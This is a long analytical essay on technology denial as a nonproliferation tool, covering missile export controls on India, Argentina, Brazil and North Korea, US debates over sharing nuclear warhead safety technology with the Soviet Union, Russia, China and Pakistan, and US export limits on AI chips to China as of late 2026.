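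The delay in launching satellites was much shorter than the delay in making engines, because India had the finished Russian stages. The first GSLV flew with one on 18 April 2001, five or six years after its target date of 1995–96. Problems with the rest of the rocket and late Russian deliveries contributed to this delay. Frontline counts two successes in the Russian stages' six flights, and attributes two of the four failures to the Russian stage and the other two to India's own booster motors. Deccan Herald's *GSLV chronology* (2014) marks four of the six flights as successful. The count depends on whether a launch that put its satellite in the wrong orbit is considered a success.

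Goswami cites India's space sector to support the idea that alternatives developed under constraint can eventually outperform established ones. The 2014 stage is poor evidence for this, because it closely followed the Russian design and flew half a century after the first American hydrogen engine. The larger cryogenic engine that India first sent into orbit in 2017 is better evidence, because it was an Indian design and its rocket has since launched spacecraft to the Moon. India might have built such an engine sooner with Russian help, but it might also have had less reason to design its own.

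### What the refusal left untouched

India's missiles use solid fuel or liquids that can be stored at ordinary temperatures, so losing the cryogenic technology hardly affected them. In April 2012, almost two years before the Indian cryogenic stage worked, India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 km. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists reports that Russia had been helping India with a submarine-launched missile, the Sagarika, since the mid-1990s. If those reports are right, American pressure stopped Russia from transferring engine technology for a satellite launcher but not from helping with a nuclear missile.

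The larger gain for the United States was in Russia. In January 1993, under threat of sanctions, Russia introduced export controls modelled on the MTCR's, and it joined the regime in 1995. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 study for the US Congress, predicted that nearly $650 million of NASA purchases would keep Russian engineers employed and help sustain Russia's commitment to the regime. Hundreds of unpaid missile specialists in Russia were a far greater proliferation risk than one Indian rocket stage. Russia's compliance was imperfect, as the reported submarine work shows, but it was probably better than it would have been without the money.

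### Argentina's Condor II

Argentina gave up its Condor II missile altogether. Its air force was developing the two-stage, solid-fuel missile in the 1980s to carry about 500 kg for about 1,000 km. The project grew out of a smaller research rocket. European companies, many of them West German, supplied the technology, and Egypt and Iraq were partners and provided funding.

The MTCR's founders put pressure on the companies and their governments. In 1988 American customs officials broke up an attempt to smuggle missile materials from California to Egypt, and Egypt withdrew soon afterwards. Debt and hyperinflation had also made the project hard for Argentina to afford. President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, wanted close relations with Washington and firmer control over the armed forces. His government announced the end of the Condor II in 1991, later sent missile parts abroad for destruction,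 and joined the MTCR in 1993.

Export controls delayed Argentina's missile and raised its cost, but they worked because the country depended on foreign suppliers, had lost its partners, and faced no threat that called for a missile of that range. Its rivalry with Brazil was also easing. A government that thought its survival depended on the missile would probably have continued the program.

### Brazil's launcher and the Alcântara explosion

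Brazil's satellite launcher, the VLS-1, had civilian aims but military management, and an air force institute built it. It weighed 50 tonnes, had seven large solid-fuel motors in four stages, and resembled a missile more closely than most space rockets did.

Brazil had begun with generous foreign help. NASA trained its first launch teams, one of its early research rockets followed a Canadian model, and the engineer who led work on the later ones had spent years on French space vehicles. In 1978 France offered to develop a launcher with Brazil. The government declined because of the cost and because French industry would have done most of the work. In 1979, eight years before the MTCR existed, it adopted a national plan to build at home instead. Brazilian firms had already developed a high-strength steel for rocket casings at a fifth of the cost of the imported kind.

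The first VLS-1 failed in 1997 when one of its four first-stage motors did not light, and the second exploded in flight in 1999. On 22 August 2003 the third was standing in its assembly tower at Alcântara, on Brazil's northern coast, when a first-stage motor ignited without warning. The fire killed 21 engineers and technicians.

Investigators traced the ignition to a detonator that went off by itself, but could not determine whether the trigger was a stray current in the firing circuit or a static discharge inside the detonator. Their findings, in Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório da Investigação do Acidente Ocorrido com o VLS-1 V03* (2004), mostly concern how the institute had run the project. None of the six general conclusions mentions a foreign embargo.

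A mechanical safety device might have stopped the detonator from lighting the motor. The institute had removed these devices after one malfunctioned in 1997 and relied on a relay box instead. Since the second rocket, it had also used unshielded wire in the firing circuit, although the original design called for shielded wire, which resists stray currents. An engineering group had approved the change in a 1998 memorandum because shielded wire was unavailable, without consulting the project's managers.

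Shielded wire is the only item for which an embargo might have played a part, since the memorandum arose from a shortage. The investigators treated the episode as a failure of quality control. Their interviews with staff point to a domestic cause for shortages in general, because public purchasing rules forced the institute to buy slowly and from the cheapest bidder. On the safety device, the investigators quoted a 1984 American military standard that requires crews to be able to make firing circuits safe by hand at any stage of ground work. The relevant lesson was in print before the accident, as it was before the cable fire at Narora.

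The death toll resulted from how the institute organised the work. Each team had sent only the people it needed for its own task, but nobody assessed the danger of having 21 people in the tower at once after two motors had been connected to the firing circuit. Some of their tasks could have been done earlier or later. Labour rules required the institute to have at least one safety engineer and four technicians, but it had only one technician and an assistant.

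Lack of money and staff explains much of this neglect. A 1988 decree barred the public service from hiring, even to replace people who left. The institute's parent aerospace centre had 4,183 civilian posts in 1985 and 3,422 in 1994. It hired 433 people in 1994, but 179 of them later resigned. Between 1999 and 2000 it lost 90 more, some of them to the aircraft maker Embraer. In 1999 the launcher programme received little beyond the cost of that year's launch. The investigators thought that long scarcity might have made it harder for staff to notice how far safety had declined.

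The embargo could still have contributed indirectly, by making parts more expensive and prolonging the programme. But Brazil had joined the MTCR in 1995, and its own pay and hiring policies caused the worst staff losses. The programme's isolation from potential partners, most of them in Brazil, may have mattered more. Carlos Henrique de Brito Cruz, a member of the commission, told Pesquisa FAPESP in *Radiograph of a tragedy* that closer ties with universities, companies and other institutes would have helped the programme find problems before they did harm. Brazil later abandoned the VLS-1 without a successful flight.

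### North Korea as a supplier

Argentina and Brazil valued their relations with the United States and Europe, so American and European governments gained some influence over them by refusing to supply technology. North Korea had no such relations to protect, and it built a business exporting missiles. It obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, learned to copy them, and supplied about a hundred to Iran during its war with Iraq. It then enlarged the design into the Nodong, which had a range of more than 1,000 km.

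Braun and Chyba describe North Korean help to the missile programmes of Iran, Libya and Pakistan. Pakistan received plans for North Korea's Nodong missile as early as 1993, according to the Pakistani, South Korean and American officials they cite. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998, and Iran tested its own, the Shahab-3, three months later. China, also outside the MTCR, had sold Pakistan shorter-range missiles in the early 1990s.

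Denial had created a market that North Korea could serve with old technology. Its missiles were inaccurate and slow to fuel, but they could carry a nuclear warhead to a neighbouring capital. Buying them saved Pakistan several years of development and made the MTCR's restrictions largely irrelevant there.

The regime had little backing in international law. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship called the So San in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scuds, bound for Yemen, hidden under sacks of cement. The United States let the cargo go because no rule of international law forbade North Korea to sell missiles or Yemen to buy them. The UN Security Council did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006. Russia voted for that ban and remains a member of the MTCR, but it has fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine since late 2023.

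### Judging the regime's record

In *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry finds that the regime helped to end or contain missile programmes in countries such as Argentina and South Africa, but had much less effect on determined states such as India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. He therefore recommends adding measures such as regional bans, verification, and help with space launches for states that give up missiles.

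In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) review export controls since the start of the Cold War. They conclude that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and spurred them to develop their own technology. They prefer what they call cooperative management, in which states may trade and develop a technology under agreed rules and some form of checking. They argue that such arrangements have been weaker on paper but have lasted longer.

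These judgments depend heavily on the word "determined". Analysts tend to call a state determined because it persisted, so denial will almost certainly seem to have failed against it. Argentina looked determined in 1987, when it had foreign partners, European engineers and an ambitious air force. Whether denial works may depend less on a government's fixed resolve than on how denial combines with its debts, its allies and a change of president. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) claims more modestly that controls cannot block proliferation completely but do make it harder, which fits the missile cases well.

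### Launch notices in place of inspectors

States adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, the main international agreement on ballistic missiles, in November 2002. It grew out of discussions among MTCR members, but any state may join, and more than 140 have done so. Subscribing states promise to show restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles, to publish a yearly outline of their missile and space-launch policies, and to notify one another before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. They may invite foreign observers to their launch sites. The code is a political commitment and does not cover cruise missiles.

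The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to the Hague Code of Conduct. China, North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt do not, so the code does not cover most of the states whose missiles cause the greatest concern. Brazil has also stayed out, although it is in the MTCR. Some states outside the code exchange launch notices in other ways. Pakistan, for example, agreed with India in 2005 that each would warn the other before testing ballistic missiles.

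A launch notice reduces the risk that someone will mistake a test for an attack. It does not show other governments how many missiles a state has or what its factories are making, and it gives them no right to inspect those factories.

Missile factories can be inspected. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to abolish their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a factory in the other's territory for 13 years. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no choice but to accept UN inspectors, who checked that it kept to a missile range limit of 150 km. Both sides gave something up in the 1987 treaty, but the MTCR has never offered a state outside it a comparable exchange, such as cheap satellite launches in return for open factories.

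### India joins the regime

In 2005, as part of its nuclear agreement with the United States, India promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines without being a member. It applied to join in 2015, but Italy held up the decision. Italy was in a dispute with India over two Italian marines accused of killing fishermen, and it dropped its objection after the second marine went home. India joined the Hague Code at the start of June 2016 and became the MTCR's 35th member on 27 June.

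India agreed to apply the regime's lists and guidelines to its own exports, and it must give notice of its launches under the Hague Code. It did not have to limit its missiles or admit inspectors. This was a concession, because since 1993 the United States had generally expected new members that were not recognised nuclear powers to give up Category I missiles, as Argentina had done, though it later made exceptions. As in the nuclear waiver of 2008, suppliers accepted India's arsenal in exchange for its help in controlling what others could buy.

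India benefited quickly from joining the MTCR. It makes the BrahMos cruise missile with Russia, and the two countries had kept the missile's range just under the regime's 300 km threshold. After India joined, they agreed to extend the range of the version for India's own forces. India sold a shorter-range version to the Philippines and delivered the first missiles in 2024.

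## Sharing nuclear warhead safety technology with rival states

By admitting India to the MTCR, suppliers accepted an arsenal they had failed to prevent. Once a rival has nuclear weapons, the states that tried to deny it the technology start to worry about how safely it keeps those weapons. An accidental or unauthorised explosion could kill huge numbers of people, and a government might mistake it for an attack. The United States has long experience of preventing such explosions. But the knowledge needed to make a warhead safe overlaps with the knowledge needed to build one, so help with safety can also help a rival build warheads.

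### Locks, sensors and safer explosives

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The people guarding the weapon cannot arm it until they receive a code from a higher authority, so the lock protects against thieves and rogue officers. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, first to weapons it kept in Europe.

An environmental sensing device protects mainly against accidents, such as a warhead falling off a lorry. It stops the weapon from arming until its sensors detect conditions that only real use would produce, like the acceleration of a missile launch.

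Designers can also make the warhead itself safer. Every nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive that starts the nuclear reaction. In a "one-point safe" weapon, an accidental detonation at any single point in that explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. Insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact, reduce the danger further. A state can explain the principle of a coded lock without discussing the warhead's design, but advice on one-point safety soon leads to questions about how the warhead works.

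### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to compare four cases in which the United States considered sharing nuclear warhead safety technology with a rival. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and with Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld it from China in 1990–99 and from Pakistan in 1998–2003. Ding chose cases in which he thought Washington wanted to help, so a lack of will could not explain the refusals. He concludes that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and on how much the two countries' weapons scientists already trusted each other.

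In the early 1960s, the main thing to share was the idea of putting locks on warheads. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the new American locks in a public speech in December 1962. Soviet engineers already knew how to build warheads, so they could design their own locks once they knew that such locks worked and that another nuclear power considered them worth having. They could do this without showing Americans a Soviet weapon or relying on an American device. It is hard to say how much the Soviet locks owed to American hints, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

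More advanced safety devices are harder to share because they have to work with the rest of the warhead. Engineers must know how the lock, the sensors and the wiring will behave together in a crash or a fire. Much of this is tacit knowledge, so sharing it means discussing real weapons, and each side has to trust that the other is not there only to spy.

American and Russian scientists had some grounds for that belief by 1994. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1992 Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, made his first visits to the two main Russian weapons laboratories. An agreement of December 1994 allowed the two governments to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

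The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, including on helicopters and night-vision goggles. Washington had also considered sharing permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of a warhead, but decided that the law did not allow it.

### Reasons to refuse

According to the same New York Times report, Pakistani officials suspected that any American device in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". The fear is reasonable, because a lock exists to stop a weapon from working and the recipient cannot easily prove that only its own codes will operate it. The supplier could remove this doubt by revealing the whole design, but that might also show how to defeat the supplier's own locks. If the supplier shares only the idea, the recipient builds the device itself,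 which avoids both problems.

American officials also cited the NPT, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons or control of them to anyone, or to help other states acquire them. This is a weak reason for refusing China, which is a recognised power. It is a stronger reason for refusing Pakistan, which first tested in 1998 and is not a recognised power, although it is doubtful that a device that makes a weapon harder to fire helps a state acquire one.

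Another objection is that safety help rewards proliferators. A state that builds a bomb in defiance of suppliers would get expert help and some recognition as a nuclear power. No government is likely to start a weapons programme to get this help, but the recognition could matter more, particularly if other states without nuclear weapons noticed it.

The objection about deployment is more serious. Pakistan was widely thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which is a crude but effective safeguard. A government with reliable locks might be more willing to assemble its weapons, spread them among field units and keep them ready to launch. Each weapon would be safer, but there would be more ways for a crisis to go wrong. Locks therefore reduce the overall danger if the recipient would have deployed assembled weapons anyway, but they may increase it if they lead the recipient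 to do so.

Safety work can also improve performance, as Canada found when it helped Pakistan's Karachi reactor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent for making Chinese AI safer, but warns that such help could also advance China's capabilities. Politicians who help a rival with its nuclear weapons are also easy to attack at home, and they cannot point to the accidents they prevented. The American exchanges with China ended largely for this reason.

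### Los Alamos and China's weapons scientists

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account of those exchanges by someone who ran them. Hecker thinks they were the right policy, which may bias his account.

Contact between Los Alamos and China's weapons programme grew out of ordinary physics research. In 1964 the American Ray Nix and the Chinese Yang Fujia worked in the same research group in Copenhagen. Nix went on to Los Alamos, and Yang to Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in July 1978 and became the main link between the two sides, although few people knew then how close he was to the weapons programme.

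In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew went as a private citizen and was the first Westerner to see it. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, citing the NPT. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

China kept opening its sites to Americans. In June 1990 five Americans, three of whom worked in intelligence analysis, visited Lop Nur. Pan, who has written on the history with Hecker, reports in The Foreign Service Journal that what American visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests. When Chinese weapons scientists asked in 1994 to see the American test site in Nevada, the Energy Department refused.

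Hecker and his colleagues concluded that year that China relied on strict handling rules to keep its warheads safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to contain insensitive explosives. The laboratory suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. In October Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, at Mianyang in Sichuan. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety, and said they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements before a test ban. China carried out a test that week without Hecker's knowledge. According to research by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, the test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead.

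Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and move on to weapon safety later. Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, supported him. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Civilian laboratories on both sides joined, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the weapons designers.

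The two countries' laboratories began holding workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Their main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. They never began joint work on warhead safety.

### The Cox Report and its aftermath

In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. It then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had shown that China held secret information about American warheads, including the W88, which the United States carries on submarines. In a classified report completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American weapons. The New York Times reported in March that the secrets had come from Los Alamos,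 and the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Lee later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence on the government's behalf. It found that spying had probably sped up China's work, and that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between laboratories might be valuable for safety. But the exchanges had already become a political liability, and China ended its weapons laboratories' part in them.

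Attempts to revive the exchanges failed even when relations improved. In 2004 China asked for an official American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that the accusations had also hurt China's weapons scientists, because even their friends and families now believed they had stolen their success.

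Civilian cooperation lasted much longer. Chinese specialists who had trained at American laboratories since the 1980s laid the foundations of China's system for accounting for nuclear material. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2016 China opened a training centre for nuclear security staff near Beijing, built with American help. Hecker believes that these improvements also reached China's weapons sites through its civilian institute, but acknowledges that Americans lost the contact that would have let them check.

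China's weapons laboratories had also been working with Russia's since 1992, and in a June 2020 letter the Chinese academy's president described that cooperation as continuing. Hecker's review of Russian sources found much joint research relevant to weapons but little on safety, security or the control of nuclear material. China said it had demonstrated insensitive explosives, a safety feature, in a July 1996 test. The American refusal therefore did not keep China's warheads unsafe for good, but it deprived the United States of one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme.

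### Unofficial contact in 2026

When governments stopped, universities and private institutes took over some of the work. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 until the pandemic stopped it in early 2020. The participants worked through hypothetical cases of terrorism with radioactive material and discussed how to verify an agreement with North Korea. To avoid disputes over technology transfer, they concentrated on defining threats and what a security system would have to do, and left the hardware to each country.

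Several unofficial channels were open in 2026. In July the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) and two Chinese organisations held a meeting on nuclear security at the jointly built training centre. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that official channels on nuclear security are down. In November, NTI took former American officials to Beijing for a third round of talks on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state searches its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The two sides worked on shared principles for these reviews. This resembles the American approach of the early 1960s, because each country can apply a principle without showing the other its weapons.

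The Pacific Forum, an American institute, runs a separate US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons policy. The dialogue lost its US government funding in 2019 and met again in March 2024, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*. *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the two countries still differ over which issues should come first.

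*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Chinese officials had last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023.

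### How well Ding's explanation holds up

Hecker's account supports part of Ding's argument. China had learned the general idea of a PAL without any cooperation before it asked for help in the early 1980s, and it wanted the technology itself. Hecker also planned to leave weapon safety until scientists had built trust on easier subjects.

But his account casts doubt on the claim that Washington wanted to share with China. A few senior officials did, while the State Department and most of the rest of the government wanted a narrow, closely controlled programme. Distrust between the scientists does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Chinese had shown Americans their test site and proposed joint work on safety, and Washington's restrictions weakened the personal ties. Ding could reply that scientists with a longer record of cooperation would have been harder to overrule. That may be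 true, but political will and trust were too closely connected in this case for the study to treat one as fixed and credit the result to the other.

Moscow was also the recipient in both successes. It had a huge arsenal and had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 45 or 46 for China, so American safety advice could do little to strengthen its forces. Hecker says Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would have had more to learn. After 1991 there was also an urgent fear that Russia would lose control of its weapons and materials. Any of these differences could explain why the United States helped Moscow and refused Beijing and Islamabad, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

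Ding's choice of cases limits his conclusion in another way. He studied only cases where he judged that Washington was willing to share, so he can examine what stops a willing government but not how often governments are unwilling. If unwillingness is the usual obstacle, more contact between engineers will achieve little by itself. Such contact still has some value, because scientists who know each other can act quickly when a government changes its mind, as American and Russian scientists did after the Soviet collapse.

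## Limits on AI chips and China's computing capability

China was already building its own warheads when the United States refused to help it install locks on them, but it still buys AI chips from abroad because its factories cannot make enough good ones. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit how many it can get. No equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exists for chips. The United States writes its own rules and has persuaded a few allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict exports of chipmaking machines as well.

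These chips supply most of the world's compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and running it for millions of users takes more.

### A short chain of suppliers

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough that the die does not sit idle. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips also go through packaging, the step that joins die and memory. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC's most advanced factories need to print the finest circuit patterns.

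A newcomer would have to master all of these steps, each of which depends on tacit knowledge built up over years. Many countries have built basic gas centrifuges, a 1960s technology, with modest means, but nobody has built a modern chip factory that way.

The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American software or tools. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with them. It now limits finished AI chips, the machines that make them, high-bandwidth memory and, since November 2026, the remote use of chips in other countries. Denying China finished chips reduces its computing power at once, while denying it the machines limits its own chip production for years.

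### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export control rule in October 2022. A later Federal Register notice divides it into controls on advanced chips and supercomputers and controls on chipmaking equipment. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the chip limit covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

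Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips kept most of the processing power but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained a well-known model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to these chips by limiting total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the new limit. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, but Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it.

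US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights (learned numerical values) of some advanced models. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and said in July that it would grant the H20 licences. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 8 December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire rates at more than six times the H20's processing power.

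BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, formalised the H200 decision. BIS now considers licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800. Nvidia's newest chips are far above the limit.

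BIS (2026) announced the next rule, which covers remote use of chips, on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could usually rent one lawfully in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers customers whose parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries.

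BIS defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counting linked data centres together. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips or 220 of its more recent B300s. A Chinese company can still rent enough for ordinary business software, but far less than it would need to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.

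The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts many sales to American companies there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary judged these five countries to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. The new rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies may lawfully build and use from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*.

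### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

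Huawei's newest Ascend chip has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its transistors are about half as densely packed as TSMC's. Huawei plans to compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips into one system. This may work for some tasks, but data has to travel further between chips, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

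Memory is a tighter constraint than lithography for now. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's production by the source of its memory.

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
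| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could increase its monthly production of wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

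Huawei's earlier output also owed much to foreign factories. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, reports in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Since the 910C uses two dies, those chips needed roughly two million dies, so the TSMC stock could have covered all of them. Much of Huawei's apparent self-reliance between 2023 and 2025 resulted from a failure to enforce export controls, as Pakistan's did when Khan's network bought equipment in Europe for the country's centrifuge plant.

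### China's share of the world's compute

A country's usable compute also includes what it bought before the rules, bought under licence or obtained in spite of them. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records, which works because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives Epoch AI's October 2026 figures. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 18 per cent by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips.

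Chinese sources give a higher figure. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that China has 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent, according to Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, in the state-run Global Times. But those percentages cover all computing, including ordinary servers, so Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to AI computing capacity.

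The gap is wider among the largest sites. Only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres are in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

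These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity China has lost to the controls. Liang reports that the largest centres, including those under construction, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million and a Chinese share of about 4.4 million. Before the controls, according to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. If China had bought the same share of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have received about five million H100-equivalents in that year alone, more than all the AI compute it now has. The loss is probably smaller, because American companies have raised their spending so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway. But even half that amount would be nearly three times Huawei's production for the year.

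Washington still refuses to sell China Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing has been partly responsible for the shortage of H200s since December 2025. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November. The two governments had set conflicting conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American regulators wanted the chips used only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

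### Smuggled and rented chips

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. They compare the number of chips leaving factories in the supplying countries with the number that data centres outside China report, and have consistently found too few data centres to account for all the chips. Their detailed model is available only to paying subscribers.

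Nanos and colleagues check the result against public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships goods, whereas China records where goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for China. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, a price only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the flow visible in these statistics is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

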